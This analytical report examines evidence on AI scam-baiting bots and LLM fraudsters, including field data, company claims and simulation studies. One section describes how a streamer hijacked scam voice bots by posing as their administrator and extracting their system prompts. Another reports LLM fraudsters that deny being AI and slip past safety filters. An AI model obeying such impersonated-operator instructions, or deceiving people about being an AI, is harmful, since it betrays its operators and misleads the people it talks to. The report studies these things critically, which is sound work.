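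Their figure means that one fraudster in 20, or about 64 of the 1,285, came back after more than 28 days. The probability that a fraudster who has been silent that long has gone for good is slightly different, because those who came back also went quiet for good later. If every conversation eventually ends, there were 1,349 long silences, of which 64, or 4.7%, ended in a reply. The true share is probably higher, because replies that arrived after the records stopped weren't counted. If the records covered only the first 30 days of a silence, for example, they would miss a reply sent after 40.

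The 28-day cut-off is a rough guide at best, because the data behind it also contradict the rest of the paper. In the human-edited period, the longest silence averaged 6.8 days but the conversations averaged only 5.2 days, and a silence can't last longer than the conversation it is part of. The same analysis counts 33 successes instead of 466.

The cut-off also applies only when a fraudster stops writing, so one who sends a new excuse every morning will never trigger it, however little progress the bot makes.

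Reply speed may be a more useful signal. Fraudsters who revealed an account had a median reply time of 2.4 hours, compared with 6.9 hours for the others. The bot probably can't make fraudsters reply faster by answering faster itself, because the two sides' reply times were only very weakly correlated (0.083).

### What Apate and O2 say about their bots

Apate.ai, a Sydney company that grew out of research at Macquarie University, works on a much larger scale but publishes far less. Phone companies divert suspected scam calls to its voice bots, and it also sets up phone numbers for fraudsters to find. Other bots answer texts and emails. *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (Lacsina, October 2026) reports the company's claim that its bots had wasted 17 years over 2.5 million conversations, an average of about 3.6 minutes each.

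Earlier figures imply much shorter calls. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body, describes a pilot with the Australian phone company TPG Telecom that diverted more than 280,000 calls and wasted more than 100 days, or about 31 seconds a call. In *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, from Australia's Economic Accelerator, Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, says one phone company blocks almost 10,000 calls a day with the technology and that all the bots together use up 600 hours a month. If each blocked call reached a bot, the average was about seven seconds.

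These averages could be consistent with the 3.6-minute figure. TPG had diverted nearly 590,000 calls by October 2026. If those calls averaged 31 seconds, Apate's other conversations would have averaged about 4.5 minutes.

Many of the shortest calls probably involved no person. ISPreview (2025) explains that fraudsters often use machines to dial huge numbers of people and assign staff only to the tiny minority who might fall for the scam. Lenny's log also included calls with no person on the line, yet its calls still averaged at least 71 seconds. This doesn't show that Lenny is the better bot, because people chose which calls to forward to Lenny, while TPG's network diverted calls automatically.

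Apate mostly publicizes its longest calls. The TPG record was 54 minutes, but with 280,000 attempts even a poor bot would have a few very long calls. In Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* (2025), Kaafar said that conversations of 20 to 27 minutes happen "very, very often". But the TPG calls averaged 31 seconds, so at most about 2.6% of them could have lasted 20 minutes, even if every other call had ended instantly.

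The interviewer asked Kaafar whether fraudsters often realize they are talking to a bot. He answered with call lengths and a story about his team celebrating the first time a scammer swore at a bot. We can't tell from either how often fraudsters caught on, and a scammer who has just recognized a bot may well swear at it.

Estimates of the money saved depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the bots. Kaafar estimates that Apate helps prevent more than A$1.7 million of losses a month, based on an average loss of A$2,365. That implies about 720 victims saved a month, or one for every 50 minutes the bots talked, but nobody observed these prevented losses. TPG could also have protected its customers by blocking the calls. Unlike blocking, the bots also waste fraudsters' time and may collect information.

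The Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses this information for near real-time alerts and blocks, but CommBank (2025) doesn't say how many frauds these stopped. 紫牛新闻's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the bank's reported scam losses fell by 76%. It also warns that Apate's totals come from the company itself and that the news outlet had seen no full independent audit. The bank describes the bots as one of several anti-fraud measures, so we can't attribute the whole fall to them.

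Britain's best-known scam-baiting bot is Daisy, which the phone company O2 launched in November 2024. It transcribes the caller's speech, uses an LLM to write a reply in the character of a chatty grandmother, and reads the reply out in a synthetic voice. At the launch, Virgin Media O2 said Daisy had kept "numerous fraudsters on calls for 40 minutes at a time", but gave no average. By January 2025, Daisy had taken more than 1,000 calls and spent "hundreds of hours" on them. If that means at least 200 hours over about 1,000 calls, the average call lasted 12 minutes or more, but the figures are too vague to compare with Apate's.

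In a later statement, Virgin Media O2 says that fraudsters began to recognize Daisy, and concludes that they work together and share what they learn. It isn't clear whether they recognized a machine or just an old woman who never paid. A single persona seems to become less effective when it answers a thousand calls. Low message freshness would make this worse, because fraudsters who compare notes will hear the same lines. Apate uses thousands of personas, which should make each one harder to recognize.

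### Elapsed time, messages and labor

The conversation lengths in Siadati and colleagues' data include days when nobody wrote, so they are much longer than the time the fraudsters actually spent. The 1,285 answered conversations lasted 10.55 days on average, or about 37 years in total. The fraudsters sent 9,320 messages in that time. If each message took five minutes to read, think about and answer (a guess, and perhaps a generous one), they lost about 777 hours, or 19 forty-hour weeks. Siadati and colleagues don't claim to have wasted 37 years of the fraudsters' time, but a company could truthfully advertise 37 years of conversation.

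On the phone, elapsed time is a much better measure of a scammer's labor, because a human caller has to stay on the line. Apate's 17-year total is therefore more meaningful if it consists of call time, as 紫牛新闻 describes it. But the total also covers texts and emails, and the company's published figures don't show how it times those.

Message counts can overstate how much of a fraudster's time a bot wastes. In the email data, 12.4% of fraudsters' replies arrived within a minute, but only 1.3% arrived in the next four minutes. People typing their answers wouldn't produce that pattern, so autoresponders probably sent many of the fastest replies. A fraudster who handles several conversations at once, mostly with prepared text, also spends less time on each message than one who writes every message himself.

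Staff had to approve 9,477 outgoing messages, while the fraudsters sent 9,320. If approving a message takes as long as pasting one, the company used about as much of its staff's time as it wasted of the fraudsters', and its main gain was the account details.

Longer conversations are associated with more disclosures, and Siadati and colleagues conclude that persistence drives success. But the average disclosure came after 10.3 turns, while successful conversations averaged 23.4 messages. More than half of a typical successful conversation may therefore have taken place after the fraudster revealed the account, when he had good reason to keep writing because he was waiting for his money. So the disclosure may explain much of the extra length rather than result from it.

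None of these numbers by itself measures how robust the bot is. A call can run long because the bot is stuck in a loop or because the fraudster keeps changing the subject. The problem is worse for bots like Apate's, which Thomson Reuters says are meant to hold scammers in long conversations, because a loop then counts as success. A short conversation may mean that the bot broke character, or that it got the fraudster's account details on the second turn. Even the disclosure rate depends on both the bot's skill and the fraudster's eagerness to be paid.

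To measure robustness, a researcher would have to count how often fraudsters stalled, tested or redirected the bot, and how often it then kept its persona and returned to its goal without help from staff. None of the eight measures does this. A researcher could probably get these counts from the company's database for the human-edited period, because the database holds both the model's suggestions and the messages that staff sent.

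## What happens in simulations when an LLM plays the fraudster?

Simulations can supply the counts missing from the field data, because software can label every move and record the other side's response. They also let researchers stall an LLM on purpose. The two main studies come from Macquarie University, and Dali Kaafar, the founder of Apate, co-authored each. Both studies were designed to find out which LLMs make good baiters, so most of their evidence about stalled LLMs is a by-product.

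### Eight pairings of victim and fraudster

*Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) had LLMs act out 3,200 phone scams in text. The fraudster had to extract as much personal information as it could, and the victim had to prolong the call while revealing as little as possible. Each call could last up to 50 turns, with one message from each side per turn, and the prompts limited messages to 30 words.

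Each model got a prompt with two layers. The base layer gives a character's age range and manner and leaves the model to invent the rest. For the fraudster, it also sets the type of scam, which involves technical support, a social security number, a refund or a reward. The behavioral layer lists tactics. A fake support agent establishes a problem with the computer, offers to fix it, and then presses for payment. The victim acts confused, goes along with part of a request or makes an excuse. The models reasoned through these tactics before each message, but received no score or training for the task.

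GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek played victims, but only Mixtral and DeepSeek played fraudsters, because of ethical constraints on the GPT models. This gave eight pairings, with 100 calls for each of the four scams.

The researchers compared the simulations with 338 transcripts of human baiters on YouTube, which totaled 179 hours, or about 32 minutes each. GPT-4 came closest to the human baiters in message length and number of turns. However, it was stalling another LLM, which may be far more patient than the real fraudsters the people kept on the phone. The human baiters had also chosen which calls to publish, as Mango did with Lenny's.

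GPT-4 also rated how natural, coherent and engaging each message was, on a scale from 1 to 3. It gave the victims played by GPT-4 an average of 2.99 for naturalness, though it may have favored its own writing. The fraudsters scored only 1.23 to 2.29.

The models playing fraudsters repeated themselves more than those playing victims. Basta and colleagues attribute this to the models' ethical training, but a fraudster also needs the same few details throughout the call, while a victim can invent a new excuse every time. The software gave each model only the last 20 messages, so the fraudster's input left out any request it had made more than about ten turns earlier.

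The study also recorded how often victims gave away financial details, which were invented. The published percentages include figures such as 83.33%, which can't come from 100 calls. They fit samples of 6 to 23 calls per scam and pairing, about 330 calls in all. Pooling the four scams gives these approximate counts:

| Victim | Gave financial details to DeepSeek | Gave financial details to Mixtral |
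|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 46 (2%) | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 40 (38%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| DeepSeek | 32 of 55 (58%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Mixtral | 8 of 24 (33%) | 21 of 41 (51%) |

Human baiters gave away financial details in 14 to 32% of their calls, depending on the scam. GPT-3.5 almost never did, perhaps because it was reluctant to share even invented details, as Spokoyny and colleagues found with early models.

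DeepSeek and Mixtral each gave away more when a copy of the same model played the fraudster. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but together they suggest that a model's results against its own copy may not carry over to other opponents. The follow-up study tested models only against copies of themselves.

### The rules of Game of Phones

In *Game of Phones*, Basta and colleagues turned the simulated call into a formal game. The fraudster wants four details of a payment card: the name on it, the number, the expiry date and the security code. The call ends when the fraudster has all four, when it hangs up, or after 50 turns. Each side has ten moves:

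| Fraudster | Baiter |
|---|---|
| Urgency: sets a false deadline | Delay: draws the call out |
| Authority: claims official power | Obfuscation: gives unclear or contradictory answers |
| Emotional manipulation: plays on feelings | Technical difficulty: invents an obstacle |
| Incentive: promises a reward | Counter-questioning: probes the fraudster's story |
| Information extraction: asks a series of harmless-looking questions | Information fabrication: supplies false details |
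| Technical jargon: confuses the victim with difficult terms | Malicious compliance: follows instructions wrongly on purpose |
| Reassurance: offers false guarantees | Diversion: starts an irrelevant discussion |
| Building rapport: creates a personal bond | Pretended naivety: misunderstands basic ideas |
| Persistence: keeps up the pressure | Verification request: asks for credentials |
| Hang-up: ends the call for good | Reverse engineering: tries to get information from the fraudster |

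In every turn, the software prompts the same LLM five times. The first two prompts choose the fraudster's move and write the message, and two more do the same for the baiter. To choose a move, the LLM gives a probability for each of the ten options, and the software uses these to draw one at random. The fifth prompt extracts the personal details from the baiter's reply, and the software then scores the turn. Before choosing a move, each side sees the history and scores of the current scam call and of the 20 most recent ones. The models were supposed to learn from this record, since nobody retrained them.

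### How small concessions keep a fraudster on the line

The fraudster's score for turn t is:

U(t) = 1/(1 − F) + 5 · (1 − e^(−0.15r)) − 5 · t/50 + W

F is the fraction of the card details that the fraudster has so far. The first term rises slowly, then steeply, because part of a card is nearly useless, and it is set to 100 when F reaches 1. The letter r stands for the number of other personal details, such as an address or an email, and each one adds less than the one before. The third term is a penalty for time, which grows to 5 points by the end. W is a bonus of 15 for hanging up before the last turn or 100 for getting the full card, and 0 otherwise. The baiter's score is the negative of the fraudster's.

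Suppose the call has reached turn 25 and the fraudster has half the card details and nothing else. The first term is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the time penalty is 2.5, so the score is −0.5. If the baiter has also given three other details, the second term adds 5 · (1 − e^(−0.45)), or about 1.8, and the score becomes +1.3. The call is now going well by the fraudster's own measure, even though the fraudster is no closer to being able to use the card.

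The same arithmetic shows how long different concessions keep the score positive:

| What the baiter has given | Score at turn 25 | Turn at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 | 10 |
| Half the card details | −0.5 | 20 |
| Half the card details and one other detail | +0.2 | 27 |
| Three other details, nothing from the card | +0.3 | 28 |
| Half the card details and three others | +1.3 | 38 |
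| Ten other details, nothing from the card | +2.4 | 49 |

Basta and colleagues say that a fraudster with less than 60% of the card details has a negative score by mid-call, which makes hanging up rational, but this is true only if the other details are left out. If the fraudster stays whenever its score is positive, a baiter could keep this fraudster on the line for almost the whole call with ten harmless facts and no card number.

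An agent outside the simulation could have the same weakness if its designers rewarded it for partial progress. For example, a sales agent that earns points for every form field a customer fills in might keep talking to someone who will never buy. Michael's call with Lenny, in which he "arranged" an appointment, was similar, although Michael's scoring rule was unwritten.

The 15-point bonus for hanging up complicates this. A fraudster that thinks ahead would weigh the bonus against its chance of getting the full card, whatever its current score. If the full card is worth about 100 points and the smaller terms are ignored, the fraudster should stay on the line only while that chance is above roughly 15%.

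### What counts as a win for the fraudster

The published results by model are:

| Result | GPT-4 | Mixtral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster won | 49% | 88% | 41% |
| Fraudster got the full card details | 11% | 24% | 13% |
| Average length in turns | 35 | 29 | 42 |
| Baiter's most common move | Delay (34%) | Delay (27%) | Counter-questioning (70%) |
| Fraudster's most common move | Persistence (39%) | Reassurance (60%) | Reassurance (64%) |

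With 100 calls per model, the fraudster won 178 times but got the full card only 48 times. The paper doesn't say exactly how the fraudster won the other 130. Those calls probably ended in hang-ups, because a hang-up gives the fraudster 15 points and takes 15 from the baiter, and Basta and colleagues describe it as the baiter failing to use up the fraudster's time.

This reading fits the lengths of the calls. Of Mixtral's calls, 24 would have ended with the full card, 64 with a hang-up and 12 at the 50-turn limit. Those 12 would account for 600 of its 2,900 turns, leaving a plausible average of about 26 turns for each of the others.

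If it is right, most of the 88% are calls in which a stalled LLM gave up. Giving up is sensible behavior for the stalled agent but a bad result for a baiter meant to waste time. DeepSeek's fraudster, with the lowest win rate, would have stayed for all 50 turns in 59 of 100 calls.

The published table of moves contradicts this. It puts hang-ups below 0.1% of the fraudster's moves for every model, which would allow at most two in Mixtral's 2,900 turns. At least 74 of its calls would then have run to the limit, and those calls alone would total 3,700 turns. If the other figures are right, the hang-up figure must be wrong, and at least 18 of Mixtral's calls must have ended in a hang-up.

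Basta and colleagues also plotted when the fraudsters hung up. Most hang-ups came when the expected score was negative, many of them close to zero, and few came when the fraudster already had most of the card. The exceptions were mainly in early games. The researchers take this as partial support for their formula. This support is fairly weak because the models could see their scores. A fraudster that quits when its score turns negative may only be following the number in its prompt, and almost any formula could have produced that number.

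### The printed scores don't match the formula

Basta and colleagues print part of one call with a running total of the fraudster's score. The total doesn't follow from the formula at any point a reader can check.

At the start of the call the total is 0.25, although the first term alone is 1 and there is no time penalty yet. Between turns 20 and 23 the total rises by 11.87, but with half the card and one or two other details, it should have risen by between 1.5 and 3.3. On turn 24 the baiter completes the card and the total rises by 24.15, from 61.77 to 85.92. The formula gives a rise of at least 97.6 for that turn even if the 100 points for a full card count only once, and as written it seems to count them twice.

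F, the measure of card details, is also odd. The fraudster has three of the four details by turn 20 (the name, number and expiry date), but F is 0.50. It would be 0.75 if the details counted equally.

The mistakes may only be in the printed example. But if the software used a different formula, the models were responding to scores other than those described, and the analysis of which moves work best would also change.

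### How well delay and questions worked

To compare moves, Basta and colleagues built a payoff matrix for each model, a table with a row for each of the fraudster's moves and a column for each of the baiter's. Each cell holds the fraudster's average score over the turns in which that pair of moves occurred. They then calculated the Nash equilibrium of each matrix.

If a baiter delays on every turn, the fraudster can settle on whatever works best against delay. A baiter that mixes its moves in the right proportions gives the fraudster no pattern to exploit. The two sides are in equilibrium when neither could improve its average score by changing only its own mix. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the baiter's equilibrium mix also gives it the best average score it can guarantee.

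Delay is part of all three equilibrium mixes, from 12% for GPT-4 to 29% for Mixtral. Counter-questioning makes up 72% of DeepSeek's mix and 11% of Mixtral's. GPT-4's mix relies mainly on inventing information (54%), so the paper's description of counter-questioning as universally effective is slightly overstated. The simplest evidence for counter-questioning is that DeepSeek's baiter asked questions in 70% of its turns and had the longest calls.

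An LLM may be especially easy to stall with questions, because its training rewards it for answering them. DeepSeek's fraudster used reassurance in 64% of its turns and technical jargon in 25%. In an average call of 42 turns, it gave about 27 reassurances and the baiter asked 29 questions. This looks a lot like a loop, but we can't tell from the labels whether each reassurance said something new, and the researchers have withheld the fraudster's messages. All three fraudsters chose information extraction in only 2 to 5% of turns. They may well have asked for card details while using other moves, but the low rate could also reflect the drift described earlier, in which a model answers the other party and neglects its own request.

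The equilibrium figures are weaker evidence than they look. A turn's score depends mostly on what the baiter has already given away, so a move the baiter tends to make early, before giving anything away, will seem better than it is. Whole rows also have no data, because Mixtral's fraudster never used incentives or persistence and DeepSeek's never used emotional manipulation. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers filled these rows.

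Hang-ups cause a bigger problem. Under the formula, a turn with a hang-up is worth at least 11 points to the fraudster, because the bonus is 15, the first term adds at least 1, and time takes off at most 5. In a complete table, a fraudster could guarantee itself at least 11 points a turn by always hanging up. The published equilibrium values of 0 for DeepSeek, 0.067 for GPT-4 and 0.978 for Mixtral are possible only if hang-ups are missing from much of the table. Even a complete table would be a poor way to evaluate hanging up, because it scores single turns and a hang-up ends the game.

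The headline result is that the baiters' choices came 28.9 to 79.7% closer to equilibrium than those of a baseline baiter that picks all ten moves equally often. Nobody ran calls with this baseline. The 79.7% is DeepSeek's result, but always asking questions would have come nearly as close to equilibrium by one of the study's two measures (a similarity of 0.972 instead of 0.973). DeepSeek's choices also moved away from equilibrium again in its last 25 calls.

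In the comparison with *Bot Wars Evolved*, which covers actual calls, DeepSeek's average call length rose from 23 turns to 42 and Mixtral's from 21 to 29, while GPT-4's stayed at 35. But the later study also changed the opponents, the scams and the version of Mixtral, so the longer calls may have little to do with learning from scores.

### When the baiter gives in

The printed call also shows the reverse failure, in which the fraudster pressures the baiter into giving up everything it was supposed to ration. The baiter stalls well at first, asking which account the fraudster means and, at turn 5, saying it is driving and asking if it can pull over. By turn 20 it has given a card number, and it reads out the expiry date while asking why the fraudster needs the code. At turn 23 it says its phone is down to 1% battery. When the fraudster persists, the baiter answers "I think it's 2-8-3?" on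 the next turn, and the call ends with 26 turns left.

The card was invented, so nobody lost any money, but the baiter gave up the details too quickly. It could have stalled by offering a wrong code, reading the digits in the wrong order or pretending to look for its glasses. Its instructions probably made this mistake more likely, because they told it to include made-up financial details and not to suggest ending or postponing the conversation. A real victim can say she'll call back tomorrow, but this baiter had to answer every repeated request with another excuse or more of the card details.

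Baiters gave full card details in 11% of GPT-4's calls, 13% of DeepSeek's and 24% of Mixtral's. Basta and colleagues present these rates as a large improvement on *Bot Wars Evolved*, for which they report full-disclosure rates of 38%, 49% and 42%. But those figures match the earlier study's average rates for calls in which the victim revealed any financial details. A call in which the baiter gave only an expiry date may have counted in the first study but wouldn't in the second, so the improvement could be much smaller or absent.

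It is also unclear what makes the baiter give in. Basta and colleagues blame reassurance because it was so common in the calls the fraudster won, but it was about as common overall. DeepSeek's fraudster used reassurance in 61% of turns in the calls it won and 64% overall, and Mixtral's in 58% and 60%. Only GPT-4's used it slightly more when winning (26% against 22%). The baiter also gives in without the move called persistence, since Mixtral's fraudster never used that move and got the full card most often. Basta and colleagues did find that the calls the fraudster won diverged from the others between turns 13 and 25, which at least suggests that the baiter's resistance weakens over several requests.

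Politeness can have the same effect. In a sample dialogue from *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), Grok 4 poses as an investment analyst and Llama 3.1 405B plays the target. Llama repeatedly thanks the analyst for the explanation, the reassurance and the instructions, and within seven turns it agrees to a test deposit. Each time Llama thanks the fraudster, it accepts what the fraudster has just said, which makes it harder to object in the next reply. This is a single example, and Llama was playing an ordinary consumer, so it had no instructions to waste time.

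Newer models can give in when they play the fraudster, too. In Squire's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro dropped their demand for advance payment in 59 of their 60 conversations with the most suspicious buyer, while Nemotron and Qwen mostly held to their terms until the buyer left. Only five of Squire's 1,200 conversations ended without a clear result, so these models rarely got stuck. But a baiter that never intends to settle would be a much harder test, because these buyers wanted the furniture and could end the conversation, and Squire capped each conversation at 12 turns.

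### How the design shaped the fraudster's behavior

Besides its hang-up move and its record of earlier calls, the fraudster in *Game of Phones* had a score after every turn and a bonus for quitting, which a stalled agent would usually lack. Its prompt may also have revealed the stalling. The researchers withheld that prompt, but the baiter's prompt named the fraudster's moves, and if the fraudster's prompt likewise named the baiter's, it would have shown when the baiter had just chosen "Delay".

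Whether a simulated fraudster quits depends heavily on the payoffs its designers choose. If hang-ups count as wins, a fraudster in *Game of Phones* could win every call by hanging up at once. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, the fraudster loses 20 points for quitting and 5 for each turn spent on a baiter. When 30% of its contacts were baiters, it quit about 15% of conversations. Satyam and colleagues chose these penalties partly because, in versions that came closer to the disclosure rate in the field data, the fraudster almost never quit, which they thought unrealistic. We can't tell from either study how often an LLM would quit if no points were attached to quitting.

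Both sides in *Game of Phones* also knew that the call would end after 50 turns, whereas a real caller doesn't know how long the other party will keep going. Without a limit, an agent could stay in a loop for hundreds of turns, a failure that can't be observed in a 50-turn call. The cap also limits the baiter's score, so two baiters that reach turn 50 look equally good even if one could have continued much longer.

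Another weakness of the rankings is that the same model played both sides of each call, which Squire also acknowledges in that study. *Bot Wars Evolved* partly avoided this by mixing its pairs. In its results, GPT-4 gave financial details to both fraudsters equally often, while DeepSeek and Mixtral each gave them to one more often than the other.

Two LLMs can also fail together in ways a person would probably interrupt. In one of Squire's conversations, Meta's Muse Spark played both the seller and the buyer. The seller broke character and told the buyer not to send money. The buyer took this for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model's instructions, and ignored it. The seller then treated its own warning as the work of a "previous assistant" and returned to the scam, and the buyer paid. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that reasoning models slipped into the other agent's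 role in about 33% of conversations, whether reasoning effort was low, medium or high.

A better test would keep one current model as the fraudster and vary the baiter. It would remove the score and the bonus for hanging up, and let some calls run far beyond 50 turns. The fraudster would still need a way to hang up, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether it stayed because it didn't notice the stalling or because it couldn't leave.

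## What happens when fraudsters use AI agents too?

The LLM fraudsters described so far were simulations. Real criminals mostly use LLMs to help them write messages, though some have begun to let a model talk to victims by itself. Baiters would have to stall these autonomous agents, so it matters how common they are and what a criminal loses when one is stalled.

### How much of the work do LLMs do?

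*Love, Lies, and Language Models* provides the most detailed evidence, from interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had senior or specialist roles, such as team leader or money launderer.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in their drafts or a victim's messages, and the model polished, translated or wrote a reply. Fewer than 35% described experiments with more automation, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an LLM handling the whole trust-building stage, let alone a whole fraud.

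Insiders said that cost was the main obstacle to replacing trafficked workers with AI, because the workers were still cheaper than model access. Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that the compounds sometimes ransom these workers, so replacing them would also mean giving up that income.

The paper's best-known estimate is that 87% of the labor in these scams is systematized conversation that an LLM could take over. It comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it and ran the operation. The figure is a share of jobs in one workplace, and nobody measured how much of each job a model could do. Still, about 260 people there spent their days texting strangers from a playbook, which is close to what chat models already do well.

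Reports from companies mostly fit the interviews. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network whose workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets. At a security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank showed software that tracks victims like sales prospects and drafts replies to them. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), Huber said such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the scam.

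OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian operation that went further. Its social media ads led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as the flirtatious receptionist of a dating service. The chatbot asked what type of woman and relationship they wanted, then sent them to Telegram, where they received a mix of human and automated replies. A "mentor" using ChatGPT later pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but this estimate relies on claims the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

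Criminals can run agents that act more independently. In most of the hacking operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Scam compounds may be slower to automate because their labor costs so little.

### Can an LLM win a victim's trust?

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* also tested an LLM fraudster on people. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, mainly from a university community, 22 finished. Each volunteer texted two strangers for a week, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o to summarize the conversations and fill in during outages. On the seventh day, each stranger tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

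About ten volunteers (46%) agreed to the LLM's request, and about four (18%) agreed to the human partner's. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the result of an exact test depends on how many agreed to both requests. Depending on that number, chance alone would produce a gap this large between 3% and 18% of the time. The evidence on trust is stronger, because volunteers rated their trust in the LLM at 3.78 out of 5 on average and in the human partners at 3.31, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

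The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the humans. The paper describes them as university recruits with six hours of training who did the texting as part of their regular jobs, though Greenberg calls the human partner an expert in romance scams. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM asked the volunteer to try an app it claimed to have written. Many people would try a friend's app as a favor without caring about the app itself.

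The bigger limitation for a study of stalling is that the volunteers cooperated. The researchers had asked them to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and the volunteers had no reason to withhold anything or waste the agent's time. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough. The experiment also ended on the day of the request, so it can't show how the agent would have handled someone who promised every morning to install the app that evening.

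The agent's design suggests that it would have kept trying. One component detected long silences, used an LLM to judge whether the volunteer seemed open to more conversation, and if so sent a friendly message. No component estimated whether the volunteer was ever likely to do what the agent wanted. Human scam teams do make this judgment, and they drop people who have little money, rarely answer, keep having doubts or show no emotional connection. But a good baiter would pass all four checks, because it can claim to be rich and answer warmly every day.

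An LLM fraudster may be easier to recognize than the study first suggests. Only one volunteer concluded on their own that a partner was an AI, but once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but it also means that the signs were there for anyone who looked for them, which a baiter has good reason to do.

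Asking directly is less reliable. The researchers gave the fraudster's instructions to three models and put five questions to each, 20 times per question, including "Are you a bot?" The models never admitted to being an AI in the 300 answers. In newer tests that Greenberg reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it either. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when told that it was unethical to use AI to deceive people and that they should admit it. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did.

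Developers' safeguards may not stop these agents during the friendly stage. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but only 2% of simulated romance scams. The researchers counted even those 2% as mistakes because the flagged messages were innocent. Anthropic told Greenberg that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the company's own simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this test probably included the appeal for money, which a criminal could leave to a human colleague.

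### Has anyone baited a real AI fraudster?

Kitboga, an American streamer who baits phone fraudsters, has built Western Amber, a system of LLM callers. Fulcrum's *Using Large Language Models to Disrupt Scammers in Southeast Asia* describes one of its characters, Tony Sacramoni, who pitched a book called *How I Learned to Eat Soup* to a fake publisher, who hung up after an hour. Kitboga's bots can also all call one scam center at once to occupy every operator, as Frank on Fraud's *AI Bot Army* explains. But the fraudsters in both accounts are people, so these calls, like Lenny's, provide little evidence of how an LLM handles stalling.

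Kitboga has also baited AI fraudsters, though he did the talking himself. Frank on Fraud's *Kitboga Gets AI Scam Bot To Confess, Then It Starts Oinking* describes his call to a fake sweepstakes line, answered by a voice bot called Cindy. Kitboga said he was the system's administrator, running a routine debugging session. He then invented tools for the bot, including one that made it answer in a single word and another that changed its name. Cindy accepted them all, became Gertrude the Pig, grunted on request and read out its whole system prompt. The same trick worked on a bot that claimed to be from Bank of America and had asked for his account number and PIN.

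These calls are on video, so they are much better evidence than a company's description of its own bots. They show an LLM fraudster abandoning its goal completely, but the caller achieved this by redirecting it rather than by stalling. The bots treated a caller's instructions as if they came from their operator. A bot's response to this trick may not predict its response to stalling. Bots that fell for it might have hung up within minutes on a caller who kept making excuses about lost glasses, while bots that resisted it might have kept answering all afternoon. We also don't know how many bots Kitboga failed to trick, and a streamer has good reason to show the calls that went well.

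The other evidence is anecdotal. In January 2025, Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, told Marketplace that a minority of its bots' conversations were with scammers' bots, which they detected immediately. Apate keeps some of these conversations going to learn what kind of scam the bot is running and what information it asks for. Kaafar gave no counts or transcripts, and he mentioned robocalls in the same answer, so some of these bots may have been recordings.

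There are therefore very few recorded cases of an LLM fraudster being baited, and none of Kitboga's involves an LLM baiter patiently stalling the fraudster.

### Why might two machines never stop?

A chat model returns text for almost any text it receives. If software sends each incoming message to a model and sends back the result, every reply from one agent becomes a prompt for the other. For example, a baiting bot might say it can't find its card, the fraudster's agent might tell it to take its time, and the bot might thank it and say it is still looking. Either model may say that the conversation is going nowhere, or even say goodbye, but that message can prompt another reply.

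People end such conversations when they get bored or angry, or when their shift ends. Two agents need something else to stop them, such as a hang-up function that one of them uses, a limit on turns, a spending cap or a dropped line. If each exchange has a fixed probability q of ending the conversation, the average length is 1/q exchanges, which is 100 for a 1% chance and 1,000 for a 0.1% chance. An agent's q may not rise as the excuses pile up, as a person's usually does.

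Bajaj and Edwards encountered a simple version of this problem in their 2023 email experiment, where they discarded 32 conversations, about 11% of the total, because of probable autoresponders. An autoresponder answers whatever arrives, and their better bot had instructions to keep the conversation going, so neither was set up to end the exchange. Including these conversations could have made the bot look very good at holding a fraudster's attention.

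When fraudsters use LLMs, bot-to-bot conversations will be harder to filter out. Chen and colleagues looked for duplicate replies, which catches canned messages but not an LLM that words the same request differently each time. As more fraudsters automate, the longest conversations in a baiter's log may increasingly be between two bots.

Simulations show little of such loops because researchers such as Basta and colleagues stopped every call after 50 turns. Kitboga deliberately created a real one. He told one scam bot to say "oink" after every letter K, then connected it to a second scam bot in a conference call so that the two would talk to each other. Frank on Fraud reports that the aim was to keep them running for hours and use up the scammers' tokens, but doesn't say how long the call lasted or how much it cost the scammers.

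### What does a stalled machine lose?

Stalling a human scammer uses up time they could have spent on a real victim, but stalling an AI agent mainly costs its operator tokens and call charges, because the operator can start another copy for the next victim. Kaafar told Marketplace that no human would ever be scammed if scammers' bots talked to Apate's bots, but that would be true only if the scammers' bots had no capacity left for anyone else.

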